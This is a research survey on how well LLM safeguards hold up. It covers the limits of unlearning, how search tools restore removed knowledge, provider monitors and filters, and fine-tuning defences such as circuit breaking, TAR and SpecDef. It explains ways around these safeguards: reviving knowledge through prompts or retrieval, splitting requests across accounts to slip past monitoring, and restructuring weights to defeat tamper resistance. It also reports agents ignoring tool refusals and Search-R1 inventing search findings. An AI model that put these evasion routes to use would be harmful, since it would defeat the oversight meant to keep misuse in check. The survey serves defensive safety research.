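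"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which are concepts built from them. In its example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, and an animal that is big, striped and gallops is a zebra. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger to stop the model from reasoning about tigers, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can then write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but the model would then lose zebras.

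They call this ununlearning and write it as:

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

When the right prompt reintroduces the removed material, the unlearned model (M̂) answers queries about that material (X̂) roughly as the original model (M) did.

The argument applies when a developer wants the model to be unable to do something. It does not apply to privacy, the original purpose of unlearning. A person who withdraws their data wants it to stop influencing the model, and a stranger who pastes the same data into a prompt doesn't undo that.

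### How well the premises hold

Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, so their conclusion depends on several premises, including that no unlearning method can produce a safer model than one that never saw the material. This premise follows from their definition of exact unlearning and holds for any method that only removes knowledge. But developers can also train a model to fail or decline when a subject appears in its context, as circuit breaking does, and such a model can be less helpful on that subject than one that never learned about it. The argument therefore shows that removing knowledge is a limited safeguard, but leaves open what other changes to the weights could achieve.

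Shumailov and colleagues consider teaching a model that certain knowledge is off limits, but doubt that this would be enough. The developer would have to foresee each harmful use, and a user could split a forbidden question into parts that each look innocent. A user can also learn from a refusal which of several possibilities is the dangerous one.

Another premise is that the developer can't remove the building blocks without harming legitimate uses. This holds in the tiger example because every feature of a tiger also belongs to some other animal. Real subjects vary in how far it holds. A specialised technique may depend partly on general chemistry or biology, which a useful model must keep, and partly on details that have few other uses. The more a subject depends on such details, the more a description must contain for a model to work out the rest.

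The model must also be able to learn from what it reads. Shumailov and colleagues concede that some tasks can't be solved from a description alone. A model can't infer where tigers live from the fact that a tiger is a big striped cat, nor can it work out a person's birthplace by reasoning. The text has to contain facts like these. Experiments are needed to measure how often a model succeeds and how close the two sides of the formula come.

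In *UnUnlearning*, the user supplies the text that the model lacks. This limits the threat, because a person who can describe a dangerous procedure in full has little need of a model to explain it. With a search tool, the user only has to name the subject, and the model can look for the description. The paper's argument is therefore stronger for a model with tools than for the chatbot in its original examples. Shumailov and colleagues define knowledge broadly enough to include evidence available for retrieval. By that definition, a model connected to a library has all the knowledge in that library, and unlearning that changes only the weights does not remove the library's copy.

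### An open-book test of models that never learned the subject

The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come close to the ideal case that *UnUnlearning* describes, because filtering removed most of the relevant documents from their training data. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and size (6.9 billion weights) and trained on the same amount of text, so differences between them should come from the filtering.

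To build the test, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from a collection that others had assembled for unlearning experiments. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts. Each question was meant to have one correct answer that an expert would know without seeing the abstract. It was also meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers then tested every model twice, once with only the question and options (closed-book) and once with the abstract added (open-book).

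O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model did little better than guessing in the closed-book version. When given the abstract, it did much better, scoring only slightly below the unfiltered model. So a model can use information on a subject it knows almost nothing about. This is better evidence for the central claim of *UnUnlearning* than any test of an unlearned model, because unlearning may leave suppressed knowledge that a passage could revive, while a filtered model has little such knowledge to begin with.

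The filtering was also broad enough to remove more than 8% of the documents in the main training set, including many harmless ones, yet the model still learned to read a biology abstract from what remained. This supports the premise about building blocks, at least for questions this easy.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered model kept its small lead because models perform best when they combine knowledge in their weights with knowledge in the context. Background knowledge may help a model interpret the abstract, or the unfiltered model may simply have memorised some answers that it would otherwise have got wrong by misreading the abstract. In the second case, the lead would not show how well a model without that knowledge can use the abstract. Comparing the models only on questions that the unfiltered one had failed without the abstract would help to separate the two explanations.

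Models can also use tricks to score well on multiple-choice tests. On the public benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used for their main experiments, always picking the longest of the four options gives 46% correct, against 25% for random guessing. Such tricks can't explain much of the open-book result, because they would have worked without the abstract too, and the filtered model's closed-book score was close to chance. However, Claude wrote the questions from the abstracts, so the correct option probably shares words with the abstract, and a model that is shown the abstract could sometimes choose that option by matching words without understanding them.

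Even without tricks, the test measures a small part of what a researcher does with a library. O'Brien and colleagues compare it to a search system that always retrieves the right text, with nothing noisy, misleading or contradictory mixed in. The model didn't have to work out what to search for or decide which of two conflicting papers to trust. It never had to combine sources, because one abstract was always enough, and it chose answers from a list instead of writing them. Picking 5,040 from four numbers after reading a page on bell-ringing doesn't show that a model could teach seven people to ring the changes, or work out why they keep going wrong.

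These omissions all make the test easier than real research, so a filtered model with an ordinary search engine would probably do worse than its open-book score suggests. But the models were weak even for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues trained them on far less text than a commercial developer would use and did not teach them to follow instructions. A stronger model with the same gap in its knowledge might search, judge and combine sources much better.

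### How much an unlearned model regains with tools

Chen and colleagues let the model do its own searching. They used the Harry Potter questions from MUSE and questions about the first 100 people in RWKU, a second public test that covers facts about real famous people. They applied NPO to small Qwen models and then asked the same questions with and without tools. The tools included web search, a page reader and Wikipedia search. Each test also had a local database, with passages from the books for MUSE and summaries about public figures for RWKU. The tools therefore generally gave the model access to the answers.

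The RWKU forget score is the percentage of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's response. MUSE has its own measure. On both, a lower score means better forgetting. The share of the gap that tools close is:

share regained = (unlearned with tools − unlearned without tools) ÷ (original with tools − unlearned without tools)

For the largest model this gives (86.0 − 28.3) ÷ (86.7 − 28.3) = 57.7 ÷ 58.4, or about 99%. The table shows the same calculation for all five combinations of test and model, before any training aimed at tool use.

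| Test and model | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | Original, with tools | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 99% |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 82% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 80% |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 92% |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 | 60% |

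In every row except the last, the unlearned model with tools revealed more of the target than the original model did from memory. A developer who tested the model only without tools would have seen the score fall and concluded that the unlearning had worked.

The share regained overstates the effect in one respect. Tools also raise the original model's score, so part of the unlearned model's gain does not come from reversing the unlearning. A stricter comparison measures how far the unlearned model trails the original when neither has tools and when both do. For the 8-billion-weight model, the gap shrinks from 29.9 points without tools to 0.7 with them. For the 4-billion-weight model, it shrinks from 13.1 to 6.0 on RWKU and from 28.2 to 13.5 on MUSE. On this measure, tools cancelled nearly all of the unlearning in the larger model but only about half of it in the smaller one.

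The overall scores behind the 99% figure are close partly because large differences between question types offset one another. RWKU has three kinds of question. When both had tools, the unlearned 8-billion-weight model beat the original on two of them, by 87.5 to 69.6 on filling in blanks and by 92.9 to 67.9 on direct questions. It trailed by 81.9 to 95.7 on questions phrased to trick a model into revealing the answer. NPO can't have taught the model more about famous people. A likelier explanation for its higher scores is that it searched more often, since Chen and colleagues found that unlearning generally increased tool use on these questions. Chance may also have contributed.

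Most of the recovery in the 4-billion-weight model came from the tools rather than the change of format. Running the unlearned model as an agent with its tools disabled raised its RWKU score only from 44.6 to 45.8, and enabling the tools raised it to 68.6. The same model also recovered with three unlearning methods other than NPO, regaining from 53% of the gap with gradient ascent to 78% with a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know. When the researchers replaced several of the search tools with others of the same type, the unlearned model still scored 64.0.

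Some of the remaining gap existed only because the unlearned 4-billion-weight model used a tool for about 77% of the RWKU questions. When Chen and colleagues instructed it to use a tool before answering, it did so every time and its score rose from 68.6 to 89.9, well above the 74.6 that the original model scored without the instruction. A deployer can add the same instruction, so the 80% in the table is not an upper limit on recovery.

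Some of the recovered knowledge, however, came from the model itself. In one case that Chen and colleagues print, the unlearned model was asked where Stephen King was born, but the question left out his first name. Without tools, the model gave Robert Louis Stevenson's birthplace. As an agent, it searched, reported that the search had not turned up the author's birthplace, and then correctly answered Portland, Maine, based on what it called general knowledge. The fact was still in the weights, and searching or the longer conversation seems to have brought it out. Chen and colleagues count this as tool-mediated recovery, which may fit their definition, but the retrieved text did not supply the answer.

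One case can't show how common this is. Checking whether each correct answer appeared in the retrieved text would give a better idea. Whether the model remembers the answer or reads it in the text hardly matters to someone deploying it, because the answer comes back either way, but it does matter for choosing a defence. Removing knowledge more thoroughly from the weights would prevent revived memories but wouldn't stop the model from using text that states the answer. The open-book result with filtered models suggests that models could still get answers from such text even if developers prevented revived memories.

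### A benchmark on which search made answers worse

One recent benchmark appears to contradict all this. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two 8-billion-weight models, one Llama and one Qwen, after three kinds of unlearning. It used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the researchers' fine-tuning. The unlearning targeted 10 of the authors, who account for 200 questions, and was supposed to leave the model's knowledge of the other 190 intact.

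Adding search lowered the average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9. Taken alone, this drop would suggest that unlearned models resist retrieval or that search strengthens forgetting.

That reading requires the document store to have contained the forgotten authors, and the paper contradicts itself on whether it did. It lists 200 author records and 4,000 fact records in its data, which would cover every author and fact in TOFU. But the caption of its opening diagram states that the memory bank and the profile store "contain no record of the forget entity". If the caption is right, search could not have recovered the answers.

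Other results in the paper give some evidence about which account is correct. Lin and colleagues also gave the models a memory store, built from the same author profiles, and put its most relevant entries straight into the prompt. This raised the average score on the retained authors from 34.9 to 56.8, but on the forgotten authors only from 29.7 to 33.7. A store that lacked the forgotten authors would produce this pattern. However, when asked about the early life of an author called Raven Marais in one printed example, a model with memory correctly mentioned that the author's mother was a zoologist, a detail the same model had left out when it answered alone. This suggests that the store did cover forgotten authors, though the detail could also have come from knowledge left in the weights.

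Which description of the store is correct does not matter here, because both imply that it held the retained authors. Nobody had tried to make the models forget these authors, so working search should have raised the scores on them. Instead, they fell from 34.9 to 17.3, about as many points as the scores on the forgotten authors. Whatever went wrong affected all questions alike, so the drop on the forgotten authors is not evidence that unlearning withstands retrieval. Lin and colleagues also warn that the low scores on the retained authors limit what anyone can conclude about recovering forgotten knowledge through tools.

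Part of the failure came from empty answers, which score zero. With search attached, the Qwen models returned empty answers to roughly a quarter to a half of the questions. The Llama models returned none, and two of the three searched on more than 95% of questions, yet their scores fell as well. One of the three unlearning methods had barely changed Llama, which scored 50.4 on the retained authors after unlearning and 50.2 before, but with search that model scored 24.8. This doesn't fit well with Lin and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning left the Llama models with beliefs that clashed with the search results. The more likely cause is the search tool or how the models handled its results. In the Raven Marais example, the model with search described a different author's childhood.

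The scoring may have added to the drop. Chen and colleagues' RWKU measure counts how much of the correct answer appears in the response and ignores extra words. Lin and colleagues used token F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined word count of the response and the reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the reply scores 100% on the first measure and 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%, on the second. TOFU's reference answers are often full sentences, so a correct reply would also lose points if it were much shorter or used the wording of a retrieved page.

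Lin and colleagues ran the original models only without tools, whereas Chen and colleagues also ran the original model with them. If Lin and colleagues' original models had also lost half their score when given search, the search setup would clearly be at fault, and if they had improved, unlearning would be the likelier cause. Without that test, the benchmark is useful mainly as a reminder that a search tool doesn't automatically make a small model better informed. The tool has to return the right page, and the model has to operate the tool and read the results. Chen and colleagues' models mostly managed this with short factual questions about celebrities and a famous series of books, which are among the easiest subjects to look up.

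## Monitors and filters around a model that searches

The provider of a hosted model can often control what a search adds to the model's context, because the search usually runs in software the provider operates. Safeguards in the model's weights do not control this. The same software can also inspect the user's request before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user.

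### Following one request

Suppose a provider doesn't want its assistant to explain magic tricks, and a user asks how a coin vanishes. The model writes a search query, receives a page, reads it and answers. The provider can add a check at each of these steps, and can also review the account's earlier requests.

| Check on | What the provider learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The request | What the user says they want | What the search will turn up, and any purpose the user does not mention |
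| The search query | What the model is looking for | The reason, if the query is as broad as "coin magic" |
| The retrieved page | Whether the page explains the trick | Who asked for it, and what they want from it |
| The request and page together | Whether the page supplies what the user asked for | The purpose behind a neutral request such as "summarize this page" |
| The answer | What the user is about to receive | How the user will combine it with other answers |
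| The account's history | Whether the user keeps returning to the same trick | Anything the user does through another account or service |

A check on the user's request can stop the model before it acts, but it is the easiest check to mislead because the user chooses the words. Later checks have more information, but by then the model has begun to act. Checking only the answer can miss some of that activity, because a model may fetch a page and still write a refusal.

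The account's history matters most when a user divides a request into parts. Someone could ask on Monday how to hide a coin in the palm, on Wednesday how to direct an audience's attention, and on Friday how to make an empty hand look natural. An honest beginner might ask any of these questions, and no single answer explains the whole trick. Only the series suggests what the user wants, and the user may still just be curious about magic.

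### What page filters and answer filters caught

Nawal and colleagues tried several of these checks on the pages and requests from their main experiment. Their filter was Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open-weight classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. A large provider could use a better classifier, so the results are more useful for comparing the checks than for predicting how well a commercial service would do.

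When the classifier judged pages without seeing the request, it flagged 39.4% of pages that fully supplied what the request asked for and 18.8% of pages that opposed it. It passed about three-quarters of the 1,498 pages in the collection.

A better classifier would probably catch more of the enabling pages, but it would not solve the problem with opposing pages, which also made models more willing to comply. For example, a magicians' appeal to keep the coin trick secret contains nothing harmful, so a page filter should let it through.

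Many services shorten pages before the model reads them, and Nawal and colleagues tested whether this helps. Across six models, retrieval had raised the average harmfulness score by 0.92 points on the five-point scale. Replacing each page with a 400-word summary reduced the rise to 0.58 points. Giving the model only the five passages that best matched the harmful request reduced it only to 0.88. A faithful summary keeps the page's subject, and choosing passages by how well they match the request keeps the most relevant parts.

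Filtering the answers worked much better. The classifier received both the request and the model's answer, and the researchers counted every flagged answer as a refusal. The table shows the average for the eight open-weight models.

| Condition | Harmful answers before filtering | Harmful answers after filtering | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no page) | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
| Inline (page pasted in) | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
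| Agent (model fetches the page for the request) | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| Deferred fetching (model fetches the page beforehand) | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

Even after filtering, agents gave harmful answers 5.1% of the time, compared with 3.6% for models without a page. Nawal and colleagues point out that this is a 42% relative increase, but both rates are low, and the filter cut the absolute difference from 21.8 percentage points to 1.5. The filter also caught a slightly larger share of harmful answers from agents (89%) than from models without a page (85%), so retrieval did not make harmful answers harder for the filter to detect.

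Every request in this test was harmful, so the false positives don't show how often the filter would block good answers to ordinary questions, which a provider would need to know before using it. A false positive here was presumably an answer that GPT-4o had scored as a refusal or close to one, but that the classifier still flagged. Some of these answers may have been borderline, and blocking them would do little harm to an honest user.

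### Judging the request and the page together

A page that is harmless for one purpose may be harmful for another, so a filter might do better if it saw the request and the page together. Nawal and colleagues gave the classifier 577 harmful requests, each paired with a page that either opposed the request or fully supplied what it asked for. They then kept the pages and replaced every request with a neutral instruction to summarize the page and list its main points. To check that the classifier was not blocking everything, they added 488 trivia questions with suitable pages.

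| Request | Page | Flagged from the request alone | Flagged from the page alone | Flagged from both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Opposing | 96.8% | 37.0% | 83.3% |
| Harmful | Enabling | 97.3% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| Neutral | Opposing | 0% | 37.0% | 27.4% |
| Neutral | Enabling | 0% | 53.7% | 42.2% |
| Trivia question | Suitable | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

The joint check caught 86.1% of all pairs with the harmful requests and 35.0% with the neutral request. The pages were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the wording of the request.

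The classifier seems to have inferred the user's intent almost entirely from the request. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when they were given alone, and adding a harmless-looking page made it less likely to flag them. Similarly, it flagged 45.6% of the pages on their own but only 35.0% when they were paired with a neutral request.

A better classifier might weigh the two halves more sensibly, but it still couldn't distinguish a historian of stage magic from someone who wants to copy the coin trick if both sent the same page and asked for a summary in the same words. The provider can withhold the method from everyone, including the historian, or look for other evidence, such as the account's history or proof of the user's identity.

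The drop to 35.0% also overstates how much harm would get through. Nawal and colleagues measured what the classifier flagged but did not score the summaries that models would have written. Summarizing an appeal for secrecy is usually harmless, so the classifier may have flagged too many of the opposing pages, at 27.4%, rather than too few. The 42.2% for enabling pages is more worrying, because an accurate summary of those pages could give the user what the harmful request asked for.

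The classifier flagged more pages on their own here than in the earlier page test, where the rates were 18.8% and 39.4%, and Nawal and colleagues don't explain why. In the joint check, they presented the page as if it were an assistant's reply, and the classifier may be stricter with replies. If so, how a provider presents a page to its filter matters almost as much as the page's stance.

A joint check also can't run until the agent has fetched something. A provider that lets an agent search freely would have to repeat the check for every new page, which takes time and computing power.

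### Search tools that refuse

A provider can also have the search tool refuse a query and return a short message instead of a page. This keeps the page out of the model's context whatever the model does next, but the model may still answer from its weights. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied how agents react to such a message, but they used questions the tool could not answer rather than harmful ones.

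The experiment used 557 factual questions and a local index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, the researchers removed every passage that contained the answer. An ordinary search tool still returns the passages that match best, even though none of them helps. The refusing tool instead returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. An agent that relied on evidence would then say that it didn't know. The table averages the results over the two sets of questions.

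| Model | Said it didn't know, ordinary tool | Said it didn't know, refusing tool | Answered correctly from memory, refusing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | nearly 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% |

The two Qwen models almost always accepted the refusal. Haiku accepted it about half the time, and more often (81%) when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". Sonnet and Opus usually answered anyway. Their answers were often right, because they had memorised the fact, but were wrong at least as often. A standing instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better on these two models than the tool's message, but they still answered "unknown" only 17% of the time.

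Search-R1 is a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to find correct answers by searching. After a refusal, it searched more and then nearly always gave a wrong answer. In 72% of those cases, its reasoning described findings that the tool never returned. Its training rewarded correct answers but never rewarded saying "unknown", which may explain why it kept going.

These results may not carry over to harmful requests. A message that material is restricted, unlike one reporting no results, could trigger the model's trained refusals. If the behaviour does carry over, a refusing tool would do little to restrain a model that had learned the subject in training, as Opus often had. The tool would work better with a model whose developer had filtered the subject out of its training data, though that model might still invent an answer, as Search-R1 did.

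The tool also has to detect when it should refuse. In the main experiment, the researchers gave it labels showing which questions had no answer. Without those labels, the detection method that caught the most unanswerable questions used a language model to judge the search results. With this method, the tool refused at least once on 61% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 71% in the other, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that, for models that obey refusals, the weak point is the detector inside the tool. A tool that screened for harm would need a different detector, and the page-filter results give no reason to think it would be easier to build.

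### How OpenAI screens GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a two-stage misuse monitor that screens every conversation with a powerful hosted model. Fast classifiers flag biological, chemical or cybersecurity content for a slower model trained to reason about safety. The slower model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In the coin example, the fast stage would check whether the conversation was about magic, and the slow stage would check whether the answer gave away a method.

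For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that check the model's internal activations while it is writing. If the classifiers predict harmful content, the service stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one.

OpenAI says the misuse monitor covers prompts and generations, but doesn't mention a separate check on search queries or retrieved pages. Queries may count as generations, since the model writes them, and the monitor would still check material from a page if the model repeated it in its answer. Concentrating on the answer is reasonable because Nawal and colleagues' answer filter worked far better than their page filter.

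OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company blocked the agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activities. Blocking sites is simple, but it can't stop an agent from reading a hazardous document on a respectable site.

GPT-6 Astra also has a monitor for tool use, which reviews the model's reasoning and actions together with the conversation and can pause or end the conversation when it detects a serious problem. But OpenAI built it to catch the model doing more than the user asked, such as deleting files or moving private data without permission. In a tool-augmentation attack, the model does exactly what the user asked, so there is no obvious reason for this monitor to intervene.

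OpenAI uses an account's history to detect misuse spread over many requests. Accounts that reach certain risk levels get a closer automated review, and sometimes a human one. The company can then add monitoring, restrict the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend the account. It can also switch the user to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses a wider range of requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses. OpenAI takes this approach because it expects a person pursuing a biological or chemical attack to need repeated, tailored help over several steps. It is therefore less concerned about one bad answer getting past one layer.

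OpenAI has a harder time assembling a user's history when that person uses its models through another company's product. The company can include a user identifier with each request, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole product, but the identifier is optional. OpenAI also acknowledges that a user could spread permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products.

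SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested the model with its safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. For the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. The newer system let through about half as many requests it should have refused, but turned away nearly five times as many harmless ones. These figures don't separate requests that involved search from those that didn't, so they can't show whether search made the safeguards less effective.

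Filters can also make a model less useful by flagging harmless questions. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a biology question put to Claude Fable 5, the system hands the conversation to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own tests. The update helped people asking about lab results and symptoms, or learning biology, among others. The earlier filter had evidently flagged many ordinary questions because of their subject.

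### Opening restricted knowledge to trusted users

A provider that can't tell a historian from an imitator by reading their requests could check who they are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for hosted models trained without material on a hazardous subject. The provider would keep documents on the subject in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. In the coin example, the model would be trained without material on how tricks work. Members of a magicians' society could use it to search the society's library, and everyone else would use the same model without the library.

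The filtered model's open-book score suggests that trusted users might lose little under this arrangement. But O'Brien and colleagues raise the idea only in a footnote and did not build such a system, so their work doesn't show how well a model would handle real research in a subject it wasn't trained on.

Untrusted users who keep ordinary web search can still reach anything in the restricted database that is also on the web. Unless the provider filters web search as well, restricting the database is therefore useful mainly for material that is hard to find elsewhere. The provider also has to verify its users and protect their accounts, since an attacker could steal a trusted user's login. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

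OpenAI limits access to its biology model to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). But all users can run the plugin described in OpenAI's introduction to GPT-Rosalind, which gives the company's ordinary models access to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. Restricting the plugin would achieve less than restricting the model, because people can consult public databases without OpenAI.

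GPT-6 Astra will do more for users with trusted status. On one kind of security task that defenders use to confirm a flaw, the model completed 2.4% of requests under normal safeguards and 92% for approved defenders. Trusted users are still monitored, and some kinds of help remain blocked for everyone.

Another option is to make the knowledge itself removable. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train one model so that a provider can remove chosen capabilities for some users and keep them for others. This costs far less than training a separate model for each group. The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion weights, and the capabilities they isolated included a harmless one, writing code in the programming language Lisp. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes a related method for downloadable models, in which authorised users receive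 a key that unlocks restricted capabilities. Neither method would by itself stop a model from reading about the missing subject in a retrieved page, so a provider would still have to control the tools.

### When the user runs the model

All six checks on a hosted model run in the provider's software or use the provider's records, so none of them restricts a deployer who downloads an open-weight model. The request, the retrieved page and the answer can all stay on the deployer's machine. The deployer can also replace a search tool that refuses some requests with one that never refuses.

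If the deployer uses a commercial search engine, the query still leaves the machine, and the company that runs the engine can decline it, limit how many queries it accepts, or leave certain pages out of the results. But the company sees neither the original request nor the model's answer, and an agent's query may look just like a person's. It would therefore have to judge intent with even less information than the classifier in the joint check had.

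A deployer can also avoid depending on any one search company. To collect pages for their experiments, Nawal and colleagues ran their own search program, which combined results from Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. With such a program, one company's refusal would matter only if the others refused too. A deployer who searches a local collection, as Chandradevan and colleagues did with Wikipedia, sends no query to anyone.

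Websites that distribute models can take down a model or a modified copy of it. Casper and colleagues say that this can make a model much less accessible, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have. Companies that run open-weight models for customers on their own servers could apply the same checks as the provider of any other hosted model, but a customer who dislikes the checks can download the weights and stop using the service.

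The owners of documents can restrict access to them before any search takes place. O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword filter using a collection of biology papers that is available only to people who register for it, and they chose not to release the documents their filters removed. Nawal and colleagues share their web addresses and saved pages only with identified researchers who accept conditions on their use, and they let the owners of those pages ask for the pages to be removed.

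Restrictions at the source apply equally to hosted and open-weight models, and fine-tuning a model does not undo them. But they have to be in place before the material spreads, because an owner can't withdraw copies that other people have saved. They also affect every reader, including the students and scientists the documents were written for. Once material is on the open web, an owner can do little except take down the original and ask search companies to stop listing the copies.

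## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

The safeguards in a model's weights come with every download, but whoever downloads the model can retrain those weights. A tamper-resistant safeguard keeps working after a stated amount of retraining or other tampering. The amount matters because a safeguard that still works after a hundred training steps may fail after a thousand.

### How researchers measure resistance

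In each training step, a program shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to fit them. Most studies count these steps, but batches differ in size, so the counts are hard to compare. If each example contains 500 tokens (words or fragments of words), 100 steps cover 400,000 tokens in batches of 8 and 3.2 million in batches of 64. Some researchers count tokens instead. An attacker cares more about money and effort. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

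Researchers also have to decide when an attack has succeeded. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned protected models until they scored above 60% on a test of the suppressed subject or until their general language ability collapsed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how many tokens a model needed before it could predict the text of medical papers as well as an unprotected model. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a fixed budget and measured how harmful the model became.

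Any of these measures can mislead unless researchers also test what the model can still do. A model that no longer refuses but can't write a coherent answer is of little use to an attacker. A defence that stops attackers by badly damaging the model also makes it worse for honest users.

### Why no safeguard withstands unlimited retraining

An attacker with unlimited data and computing power could replace every weight with a random number and train a new model from scratch, which would remove any safeguard in the original weights. A safeguard can at most make fine-tuning require as much data and computing power as training from scratch, and researchers usually leave out attackers who have the resources to do that. Casper and colleagues conclude that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

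The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer must choose a defence before release, while the attacker sees the finished weights before choosing how long to train. Training the defence for longer gives the developer no lasting advantage, since the attacker can respond by training for longer too.

Rosati and colleagues proved a more specific limit for defences that work by slowing down learning. They start from a standard result about the number of steps, k, that training needs:

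k ≥ (L × d)² ÷ ε²

Here d is the distance between the starting weights and weights that would let the model do the attacker's task, and ε is how close to a solution the attacker needs to get. L describes how sharply the model's error can curve as the weights change. Large adjustments overshoot where the error curves sharply, so training needs smaller steps and more of them, and doubling L quadruples the number.

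A developer can raise L without changing any of the model's answers. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by 6. The developer could replace it with two parts, one that multiplies by 6,000 and one that multiplies by 0.001. The output is the same, but a small change to the second number now affects it 6,000 times as much as the same change to the original 6. Rosati and colleagues used this principle to build a defence called SpecDef. With a large enough multiplier, ordinary fine-tuning wrecked the model at every speed they tried.

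But an attacker can rewrite the model too, adding parts so that several smaller multipliers replace one dangerously large one. For example, three multipliers of 100 have the same effect as one of 1,000,000. In general, splitting a multiplier M across k parts leaves M^(1/k) in each, while the model grows only in proportion to k. When the researchers did this to a small model with the strongest version of the defence, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That might deter someone with a single cheap computer, but not a well-funded group.

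The proof depends on some technical assumptions about the network and covers only defences that slow learning by increasing curvature. Rosati and colleagues doubted that a defence could increase the distance d instead, because a pretrained model usually starts close to whatever fine-tuning requires. That may not be true of a model that never learned the subject.

### Circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and TAR

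Most attempts at tamper resistance start with a finished model and train it further. Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next as it processes text. The training uses a retain set of material that the model should still handle normally and a forget set of material that it should not. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

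loss = a × ‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖ + b × max(0, cos(h(f), h₀(f)))

Here, h₀ and h are the activations of the original model and the model in training, and r and f are texts from the retain set and the forget set. The first part penalises any change in how the model processes text from the retain set. The second part uses the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The numbers a and b weight the two parts.

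Suppose the original model represents a sentence about a coin trick as the pair (3, 4). If training moves this to (4, −3), the second part of the loss falls to zero, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Later layers that read information from the old direction no longer receive it. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking at six layers of their models by training small sets of added weights.

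Latent adversarial training also works on activations. During training, a second process searches for changes to the activations that would bring out the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well despite them. This is also meant to help the model withstand fine-tuning that pushes its activations in similar directions. O'Brien and colleagues added this method to circuit breaking and found that the combination performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, though it tended to hold up better against some attacks that use only prompts.

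TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates the tampering itself. At each stage, it fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model towards harmful answers for several steps. It then measures how strongly the copy prefers a harmful answer to a refusal, and adjusts the original weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would prefer refusal more. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give a loss that amounts to:

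loss = average over simulated attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λ × R(θ)

θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the copy's weights after the simulated fine-tuning. H measures how harmful the copy has become. R measures how far the original has drifted from its normal predictions and activations on harmless text, and λ sets how much that drift counts.

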